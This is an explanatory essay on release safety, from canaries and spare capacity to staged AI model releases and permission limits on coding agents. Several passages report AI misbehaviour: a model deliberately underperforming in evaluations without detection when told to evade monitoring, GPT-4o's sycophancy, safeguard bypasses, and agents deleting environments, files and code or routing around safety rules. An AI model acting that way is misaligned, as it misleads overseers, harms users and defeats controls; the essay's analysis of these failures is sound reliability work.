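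DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about how often they release, how often releases fail and how fast they recover. Its best-known finding is that teams that release often tend to have fewer failed releases. This is some evidence that releases don't have to be slow to be safe. However, the teams report their own results, and good engineers could explain both the frequent releases and the fewer failures. The survey also can't isolate the effect of a canary.

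### Why the effect is hard to measure

A prevented outage leaves no incident report, and major outages are rare, so even a big improvement takes a long time to show up. Suppose a company has two major outages a year and a new technique halves that number. With the same significance and power as in the canary calculation, the years of records it needs both before and after the change are

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 + 1) / (2 − 1)² ≈ 23.5

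By then, the company would have replaced most of its software several times.

Pooling 24 similar companies would cut the data needed to about one year before adoption and one year after. But companies that build cells tend to have more money and more experienced engineers than those that don't, which makes cells look more effective than they are. Some companies adopt a technique right after an exceptionally bad outage, as Roblox did in 2021, and the following year would probably have been better anyway.

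Outage counts can hide progress when a company is making more changes. If it makes twice as many changes and has the same number of outages, each change has become half as risky. Azure was already making more than 300 deployments a day when Li and colleagues studied it, and the number was rising.

Companies could measure some of this fairly easily. Davidovich and Chamley suggest running a new canary at first without letting it block releases. Releases it would have failed still go ahead, so the team can count how many cause incidents. These releases roughly serve as the missing control group, although some users suffer faults that the canary could have stopped. A company with hundreds of releases a day could also choose at random which ones get a longer bake time, and compare the harm caused by the two groups.

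### Fewer outages, but perhaps larger ones

Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about apps and websites, calls an outage large if one company gets more than 50,000 US reports in a day. Such outages occur a little more than once a week. Gioino (2026), in *'The whole internet screams at once'*, reports that outages in its US and UK data have become rarer since about 2022, setting aside the pandemic years.

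Fewer outages don't necessarily mean less harm, because a few huge ones can outweigh all the others. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 drew nearly 3.9 million US reports, while an outage at the bank Chase four days later drew about 90,000. A year with ten fewer outages of Chase's size and one more of Microsoft's would have nine fewer outages overall but about 3 million more reports.

Many small outages may be giving way to a few large ones. A small company that moves from its own machines to a large cloud probably fails less often, but it fails at the same time as the cloud's other customers. Gunawi and colleagues found that other services' failures made up 8 percent of the known causes of outages, and that Azure's outages had affected Xbox Live and 52 other services. Simultaneous failures are worse than the same failures at different times, because customers can't switch to a competitor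 that is also down.

Downdetector's figures can't show how well these techniques work, because they are counts of complaints, which depend on how many people know the site and whether they are awake. The Microsoft outage was the largest since the AWS outage 13 months earlier, but two outages are too few to show a trend.

The large outages of 2025 and 2026 show where safeguards have gaps, but not how often they succeed. Some of them had physical causes that no canary could have caught. Haranas's list for 2026 includes a cooling failure at AWS in the eastern United States and a power failure at Google Cloud in London. In London, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of three zones, and a badly configured controller contributed to the failure. Some services had trouble for about six hours.

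Spare capacity in another zone is the usual protection against such failures, but it works less well against a disaster that affects a whole region. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their workloads elsewhere.

### The price of spare capacity

Suppose n equal sites share a service's demand, D. If one fails, the other n − 1 have to carry all of it, so each needs a capacity of D/(n − 1). The total capacity is then nD/(n − 1), and the part above demand, as a share of demand, is

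spare capacity = 1/(n − 1)

To survive the loss of two sites at once, the service needs 2/(n − 2).

| Sites | Spare capacity to survive one loss | Spare capacity to survive two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | – |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 11% |

Using more sites reduces the spare capacity needed to survive the loss of one, but each site has fixed costs, such as network links and people to run it. Suppose the machines needed to carry the demand cost $10 million a year and each site adds $300,000. With n sites, the extra cost in millions of dollars a year is then 10/(n − 1) + 0.3n. This is lowest with seven sites, at $3.8 million, compared with $5.9 million for three and $6.5 million for 20.

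Whether the seven sites are worth $3.8 million depends on the cost of outages, which varies widely. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, puts the average cost of a high-impact outage at $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, the sites would cover their cost by preventing just over two hours of outage a year. A company whose outages cost $100,000 each would have to prevent 38 a year to break even.

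Teams can recover some of the cost by using the spare machines for background jobs that they can drop in an emergency. The formula also holds only if the remaining sites can absorb the traffic smoothly, but Gunawi and colleagues describe outages in which traffic from failed servers brought down healthy ones. Cells that don't take over each other's users need less spare capacity, but users of a failed cell have to wait for a repair.

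### Engineering work and slower releases

A canary takes a lot of trial and error to set up, and then it needs maintenance like any other critical system. Davidovich and Chamley advise teams to test it with a deliberately broken version of their program, and by comparing two identical versions, which should always pass. Each run needs at least 50 measurements per metric. If the monitoring system records one a minute, three runs take two and a half hours.

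Canaries still require little work compared with dividing up a whole service, which took Slack a year and a half and Roblox more than three and a half years.

The other major drawback is delay. More than a fifth of Azure's rollouts took over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Some faults can be detected only after a long wait. One update to Azure's network software, whose installer had missed one hardware revision, began causing crashes 24 to 72 hours after installation.

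Better checks can also speed up releases. Gandalf cut the time an update took to reach Azure's whole fleet by more than half, largely because release managers no longer had to settle doubtful alarms by email. This is one of the clearest before-and-after results for any of these techniques, but it doesn't measure whether outages changed.

### Slow releases and urgent security fixes

When an update fixes a security flaw, a slow release gives attackers more time to use the flaw. A simple model shows when the wait is worth it. Suppose that:

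- 1 percent of patches are bad, and a bad patch that reaches everyone causes the equivalent of a 10-hour full outage.
- A one-hour canary catches 80 percent of bad patches and a five-day rollout catches 95 percent. A bad patch they catch reaches only 1 percent of users, which is equivalent to six minutes of full outage.
- A successful break-in does as much harm as 100 hours of full outage.
- All machines stay vulnerable until the wait ends. This overstates the cost of a staged rollout, which protects some machines earlier.

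The 80 percent is a guess, but Li and colleagues do report that most catastrophic problems at Azure appear within an hour of a rollout. The table gives the expected harm in minutes of full outage, for three levels of daily risk that attackers will break in through the flaw:

| Release | No known attacks (0.001% a day) | Attackers are using the flaw (1% a day) | Mass attack (10% a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
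| Everywhere at once | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One-hour canary | 1.3 | 3.8 | 28 |
| Five-day rollout | 0.7 | 294 | 2,457 |

In the middle column, for example, bad patches add 0.01 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 600), or about 1.2 minutes, to the one-hour canary's total, and the hour of extra exposure adds 2.5 minutes. The five-day rollout is best when there are no known attacks, the one-hour canary when attackers are using the flaw, and an immediate release during a mass attack.

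Most flaws belong in the first column. A security researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) said that 1,363 of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or 1.4 percent, were known to have been exploited. Attackers may be using others unnoticed, though, and a flaw can move to the second column overnight.

Rushing also makes bad patches more likely. If it raises the share of bad patches from 1 to 5 percent, the loss is 30 minutes with an immediate release and about 33 with a one-hour canary, so skipping the canary saves only about 3 minutes, even during a mass attack.

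Azure faced this problem in early 2018, when it had to patch the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre on millions of machines. It kept using Gandalf and set it to miss as few faults as possible. This caused more false alarms, but Azure had enough engineers to investigate them all.

### The outages of November 2026

Within one week in mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, United Airlines, Chase, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency. US officials ruled out a coordinated attack and partly blamed security patches.

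Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed outages, including the NSA's, to patches for a flaw in the programming language PHP (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to fix flaws that AI tools now find faster than companies can repair them. The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth expects more trouble, which she calls a "vulnpocalypse" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*).

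The volume of patches makes the explanation plausible. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault would be 6 percent with 60 fixes and 70 percent with 1,200. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, told reporters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

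The causes given for the individual outages offer much less support:

| Outage | Cause given | Was it a rushed security patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A defect from July, reduced capacity and extra load | No, the update had been in service for months |
| Air traffic control | Network equipment work that overwhelmed an older system | No |
| Chase | A "software bug" | Unknown |
| United Airlines | A tool for calculating aircraft weights was unavailable | Unknown |
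| Apple | A faulty internal update | Unknown |
| NSA | Patches for the PHP flaw, according to Clayton | Possibly, but no details are public |

The air traffic failure grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a project to replace copper wire with fibre in Arkansas had flooded the network with data. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports more than 12,000 cancelled flights. The work took place on a Friday afternoon, when many Amazon teams don't start releases.

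On 18 November, Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes". This is much better supported than the narrower claim about security patches, which rests on one case without published details. At least three of the six outages followed a change of some kind, or four if Clayton is right about the NSA. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". Some of the experts who favour the patching explanation work for companies that sell security or software testing.

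Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, thinks the timing was mostly a coincidence, and the arithmetic supports him. Downdetector counted four large outages that week. If such outages happen independently at an average of 1.1 a week, about 2.6 percent of weeks, or one or two a year, will have at least four. Two other weeks in the past year had more than four. But on 17 November Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services, the most of any day of the year, compared with 16 on a typical day.

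Publicity probably made the cluster of outages look more unusual than it was. Whittaker (2026) points out in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that a Microsoft outage in September lasted longer but got less mainstream attention. Whittaker mostly blames decades of neglected maintenance. That explanation fits the air traffic failure, in which new equipment overwhelmed an old system, better than it fits Microsoft's.

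Even if that week's outages were a coincidence, faster patching could still be making outages more common. If so, the rate should rise over months, which Downdetector's data don't yet show. The data also couldn't identify the cause of a rise. For that, researchers would need companies to disclose whether each outage involved a security patch and how long they had tested the patch, and no US agency publishes even a running count of outages. In 2019, Uptime Institute noted that some people in the industry wanted mandatory outage reports, like those some countries require for security breaches, but thought they were unlikely to get them.

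## Staged release of AI models

AI companies also release their models in stages, but a new model can do harm even when all the software around it works. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Serving a model means running these weights on many machines and returning answers reliably, and canaries, bulkheads and rate limits help with this much as they do for email. Releasing a model also means deciding whether its answers are good and safe enough, and error rates and response times are little help in judging this.

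### An ordinary serving failure

On 9 March 2026, a configuration change disrupted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in seven regions from Australia to Sweden. The change turned on settings meant to make the service more efficient, but the program running the model didn't support them yet, so requests failed.

Microsoft had released the change in stages. The early stages had too few copies of the model for the fault to show, and the rollout finished before anyone noticed it. Monitoring took 59 minutes to detect the problem, partly because the failures returned code 400, which normally means a customer sent a faulty request. Engineers worked on a fix for three hours before deciding that a rollback would be quicker, and the rollback took nearly 15 hours. Meanwhile, the system that divides traffic between regions had incomplete data about their capacity and overloaded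 a few while others had room. The disruption lasted about 20 hours.

The incident did not depend on what GPT-5.2 wrote, and the remedies are familiar. Microsoft planned to put more copies of the model in the early stages and to stop bad rollouts automatically. It now keeps a copy of the last good routing data.

### How companies stage a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of check that the company ran on each update to ChatGPT's models. The model answered standard sets of test questions, experts talked to it, and safety testers tried to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, a kind of canary that measures people's reactions instead of machine errors. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

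The checks now start earlier. OpenAI's own staff could not use GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, until it had passed an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the previous model. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI monitors the released model whenever the model uses tools.

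The same overview reports that when testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI found this mainly in tests that asked for it, and judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor overall. But it points to a difficulty that ordinary software doesn't have, because staged release assumes that the canary will behave the same way later, and a model that can recognise a test might behave differently outside it.

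Developers keep some models at the limited stage on purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Anthropic says that in June it released one new model at two levels of access. The public version, Fable 5, used separate AI systems called classifiers to detect risky requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Selected partners got Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common* (Newton, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also available only to cyber defenders in October 2026.

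The users in a canary should resemble the rest, whereas limited access selects people who are unlikely to misuse the model. This reduces the risk during the early stage, but a month without incidents among security professionals is weak evidence about how the public will use the model.

Companies also release models to a growing number of accounts over time, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API*, 2026). They sometimes do this to manage capacity. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because it expected demand to be high and hard to predict.

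Monitoring after release catches some bad versions. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automatic monitoring detected an increase in flagged content (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026)).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

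The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity, although here the parts interacted during training.

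The update did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also did well in the A/B test, because users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the measured results and launched the update.

A bigger A/B test would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake, because the test measured users' approval and the model had just been trained partly on users' approval. Similarly, a faulty processor core that Google found could decrypt its own bad encryption and so pass the check. A better test would have measured something that the training didn't reward, such as how often the model agrees with a user who is plainly wrong. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the A/B results are good.

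The rollout was also too fast for the bake time to help. OpenAI completed the rollout to all its users in two days, then spent two more days watching the results. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. That night, engineers quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. They started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

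ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them used GPT-4o and OpenAI had held the rollout at 5 percent during those two days of monitoring, 25 million people would have received the update instead of 500 million. That is still a large first group by the standards of most other industries.

### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers because of faults in the software that served them. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three that overlapped:

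- From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more requests the wrong way, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes made very unlikely words probable. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers.
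- A model writes by repeatedly choosing from the most probable next words. In late August, engineers rewrote this step and removed a workaround from the previous December, because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable word from the choices.

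This was a gray failure, since the servers replied normally while users complained. Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could also work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

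The sample-size formula for canaries shows how hard the first fault was to detect. Suppose Claude normally answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, but 70 percent when requests are misrouted. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by only 0.08 points, and detecting that drop takes nearly 4 million answers from each group. If 16 percent are misrouted, it takes about 10,000. An evaluation that bypassed the router would have missed the fault however many questions it used.

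The harm was also spread unevenly across users, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, and some had many.

Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic find the faults (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). The company now runs quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This is probably its most useful change, because the routing fault existed only in production. It also replaced the approximate method of choosing words with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

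Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip. This helped contain the second and third faults, which didn't affect customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. But it also made the symptoms vary, which made the complaints confusing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondering whether the flexibility is worth the trouble.

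### Small changes that alter behaviour

A company can make a model noticeably worse without changing its weights or its servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it was doing things. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to write less, which reduced the quality of the code Claude wrote.

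The second change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. But many of the staff were using a different version of the program, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The third had passed weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later ran more evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop. Reliably detecting a fall from 70 to 67 percent, for example, takes about 3,800 answers from each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

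Again, much of the evidence came from users. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic promised broader evaluations, longer bake times and gradual rollouts for changes that might affect the model's intelligence. In a similar but smaller case, on 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 thinks in one mode and corrected this 25 days later.

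All of these were changes to settings or to the program around the model. If a team stages only the release of new models, changes like these can still spread quickly, as CrowdStrike's rules and Cloudflare's bot file did.

### What a million harmless conversations prove

Suppose the first stage of a release produces a million conversations and no severe harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about three per million. If the public then has a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 severe harms a day. To be 95 percent confident of a rate no higher than one a day, the company would need about 3 billion conversations without a severe harm.

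Even this assumes that somebody would notice every harm. If monitoring detects only one harm in ten, a million conversations with no detected harm are compatible with a rate of 30 harms per million, or 30,000 a day. A person who follows bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad, and may never tell the company.

Testing for a rare harm directly is more efficient than waiting for it to appear in ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 concerns a particular dangerous subject, and the model handles 1 percent of those badly. A million ordinary conversations will include about ten on that subject, and there is a 90 percent chance that the model handles all ten well. If testers instead hold 300 conversations on that subject, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Direct testing finds only dangers that someone has thought of, so ordinary use is still needed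 to find the others.

### Harm outside the canary

A canary limits damage because a bad version usually harms only the people using it. If an AI model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used the model, so releasing it to a small share of users does not cap the number of people harmed.

Suppose one user in 10 million would use a new model for a serious attack. A 1 percent canary of a service with 500 million users would include 5 million people, with a 39 percent chance that at least one is such an attacker. This is the best argument for choosing early users by who they are instead of at random, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done with their strongest models for cybersecurity.

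Harm can also appear long after the bake time. A model might write code with a security flaw that nobody exploits for a year, or a lonely user might gradually come to depend on the model. Rolling back the model wouldn't fix the code or undo the harm to the user. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns about the GPT-4o update, and a few days of A/B testing couldn't have measured that.

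### Models that can't be withdrawn

Some companies publish a model's weights so that others can run it on their own machines. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can stop offering them but can't delete the copies or make anyone install a corrected version.

All the staging therefore has to come before the developer publishes the weights. The developer could offer the model only through its own servers for some months, which would reveal many ordinary faults. It would reveal less about misuse, because people who download the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals.

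A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, or those of its partners, but its users may object. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a notice period. Users protested, which led OpenAI to restore the model for paying users within days (Willison (2025)). Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, and others preferred its warmth. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI (2026)). That is probably hundreds of thousands of people, and Fortune (2026) reports that some protested again.

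Rolling back ordinary software to the previous version is usually safe and uncontroversial. But a company may hesitate to withdraw an AI model that people have grown attached to, or come under pressure to bring it back. Sycophancy makes this worse, because the users most affected by a flattering model may be the ones who most want to keep it.

The fastest large withdrawal of AI models so far followed a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had the equivalent of a feature flag's kill switch, but no rule that could select foreign nationals, because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. It therefore removed both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying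 Fable 5*, 2026).

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute, and he lost access at 9:59 pm. He got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, which still worked.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that such a narrow bypass didn't justify the recall, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The recall took the hosted model away from its users in under five hours, which would have been impossible if its weights had been published.

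### Millions of copies with the same weights

A popular model runs as many copies on many machines. If one machine breaks, another can take over. But all the copies have the same weights, so a question that leads one to give dangerous advice will probably do the same with the others, in every cell and region. This is an unusually pure case of common-mode failure. A model's output is partly random, so asking again sometimes gives a better answer, but the second attempt is far from independent of the first.

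Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers hiring from the same applicants. It proves that both can do worse overall by using one shared ranking, even if that ranking is more accurate than either employer's own judgement. When the employers judge separately, one may spot a good applicant whom the other has underrated.

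*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

Others doubt that monoculture is entirely bad. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg model a large job market and find that, under ordinary assumptions, a shared algorithm selects weaker applicants, but it also gives more applicants their first choice and reduces the advantage of those who send more applications. Another argument for monoculture is practical. One correction to a shared model repairs every copy, and a model with many users has more people looking for its faults.

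The hiring results apply only partly to chatbots. Applicants compete for a limited number of jobs, whereas chatbot users don't compete for good advice. The correlation between errors does apply to chatbots, and for safety it matters most when the error is severe.

### Would several models act as a bulkhead?

A second model works well against serving failures. Azure's other GPT models kept running in March 2026, so an application that could switch to one of them could have avoided the 20-hour disruption. But the second model needs enough spare capacity for everyone who switches to it at once. Developers also have to test their applications with both models, because instructions that work well with one may work badly with the other.

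The protection is weaker against bad behaviour. A company could permanently assign each user to one of three different models, so that a flaw in one would reach only a third of users. As with cells, this limits the size of the worst failure more than it reduces the average harm.

Different models may share the same flaw. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Developers train on much of the same text, and they increasingly use existing models to help train new ones, which could pass on flaws.

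Suppose two models each get 5 percent of four-choice questions wrong, and an application accepts an answer only if they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25 percent of questions and would give the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, or 0.08 percent of questions. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 40 percent of the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time. The application would then accept a wrong answer to 1.2 percent of questions, about 14 times as many. This is about a quarter of one model's error rate, so the second model is still worth having, but an engineer who assumed independence would greatly overestimate its benefit.

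Having several models can make deliberate misuse easier, because an attacker who can try them all needs only one to comply. If each of three models independently refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time, the chance that at least one complies is about 3 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single model. The chance would be lower than 3 percent if the models' refusals were correlated.

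## Limits on AI agents that change live systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and change settings. An agent acts on its own output, often within seconds and usually with the permissions of the person who started it, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

Agents also increase the number of changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let the company's coding agent work without approving each step ship about 25 percent more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive anyway, but even a modest increase can overwhelm the people who check the code. Suppose a team's reviewers can check 100 changes a day and normally get 90. With 25 percent more, they get about 112, and after 20 working days the backlog is about 250 changes. The reviewers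 can let the work wait, refuse some of it, or check each change less carefully, which is the hardest response for others to notice.

### Amazon's AI-assisted changes

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to an AWS outage two months earlier. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a senior AWS employee, who said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that there had been at least two such outages.

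Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the interruption was brief and affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 regions, and it denied that a second outage had happened. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action, but this engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

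These accounts are largely compatible. The role allowed the deletion, and Kiro chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with the same role. But even if a permission has caused no trouble for years because no engineer would use it that way, it becomes dangerous when an agent treats deletion as a reasonable repair.

A second dispute, about Amazon's shop, followed in March. The website and app had failed for some customers early that month, and Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the Financial Times's account of an internal briefing, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked it partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that junior and mid-level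 engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and Fortune (2026) reports that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing a new approval rule and said the newspaper had corrected some of its claims.

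The public evidence doesn't show how many of the incidents AI contributed to. Somebody may have deleted the reference because it was wrong or embarrassing. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" but also describes bad advice from an AI tool. It concedes that its systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have". That is a failure to limit blast radius, and Amazon would need to fix it whether a person or an AI made the error.

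### Permissions and separate environments as bulkheads

For an agent, a bulkhead is a limit on what its credentials can reach. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses an incident in which the same agent could reach both a database and its backups, so the backups offered little protection. She argues that an agent's blast radius depends on what it can do, and that a warning in its instructions doesn't reduce it.

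Many agents nevertheless rely on such warnings. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to ask before it deletes files, drops database tables or changes shared systems. These instructions are sensible, but a model may not follow them. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 public cases in which coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or the controls on them, did something users had not expected. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete only old files and to show a list first, but it deleted thousands of current notes.

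Limits that software enforces are stronger, provided they work and cover what the user thinks they cover. In three of Yan's cases, the limits failed. A user of Google's Gemini CLI had written rules against dangerous commands, and the tool listed 14 of them as active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the user's code twice. In another 17 cases, the limit worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. One user's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a particular tool. The agent edited files with shell commands instead, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. Yan chose well-documented failures, so the counts can't show how common these problems are. But the cases are a reason to test a limit by asking the agent to do something harmless that the limit should block.

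Very narrow permissions cause trouble too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that programs often have good reasons to read settings outside the project they belong to. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox (an isolated environment for an agent) is safe, but somebody has to configure it for each new tool. Many people give up and widen the limits, as in Norman's example of the propped-open door. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Jarmak recommends testing both that the agent can do its job and that it can't do much else.

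Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can read passwords to configure a program and can propose code changes to outside projects. Each permission has a legitimate use, but an agent with both could publish the passwords. Checking permissions one at a time would miss this, much as Azure's device-by-device safety check missed the combined effect of a repair.

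### Caps and reversible actions

Claude Code's auto mode has a cap that works somewhat like a rate limit. A separate model checks each risky action and can block it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. If nobody is available, the program ends. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions reach the cap.

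For agents, as for Cloudflare's deletion job, caps should limit effects rather than commands. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes in about 2,000 containers (isolated running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode caught this, but a cap of, for example, 100 commands an hour might not have. Spending caps restrain an agent that rents too many machines, but not one that deletes things, because deletion usually costs nothing. Yan describes a schedule that kept running past the limit its user had set, so caps also need testing.

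Another approach is to let agents act alone only when someone can reverse the result. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that responds to attacks on a company's network. It may isolate an email or end a user's session by itself, but a person has to approve anything permanent, such as wiping data. The agent also has to write a script that reverses each action it proposes, and it tries the command in a simulated copy of the network before acting. The simulated test matters because a reversible action can still do a lot of harm. For example, quarantining the only DNS server is easy to reverse, but it cuts everyone off until somebody does.

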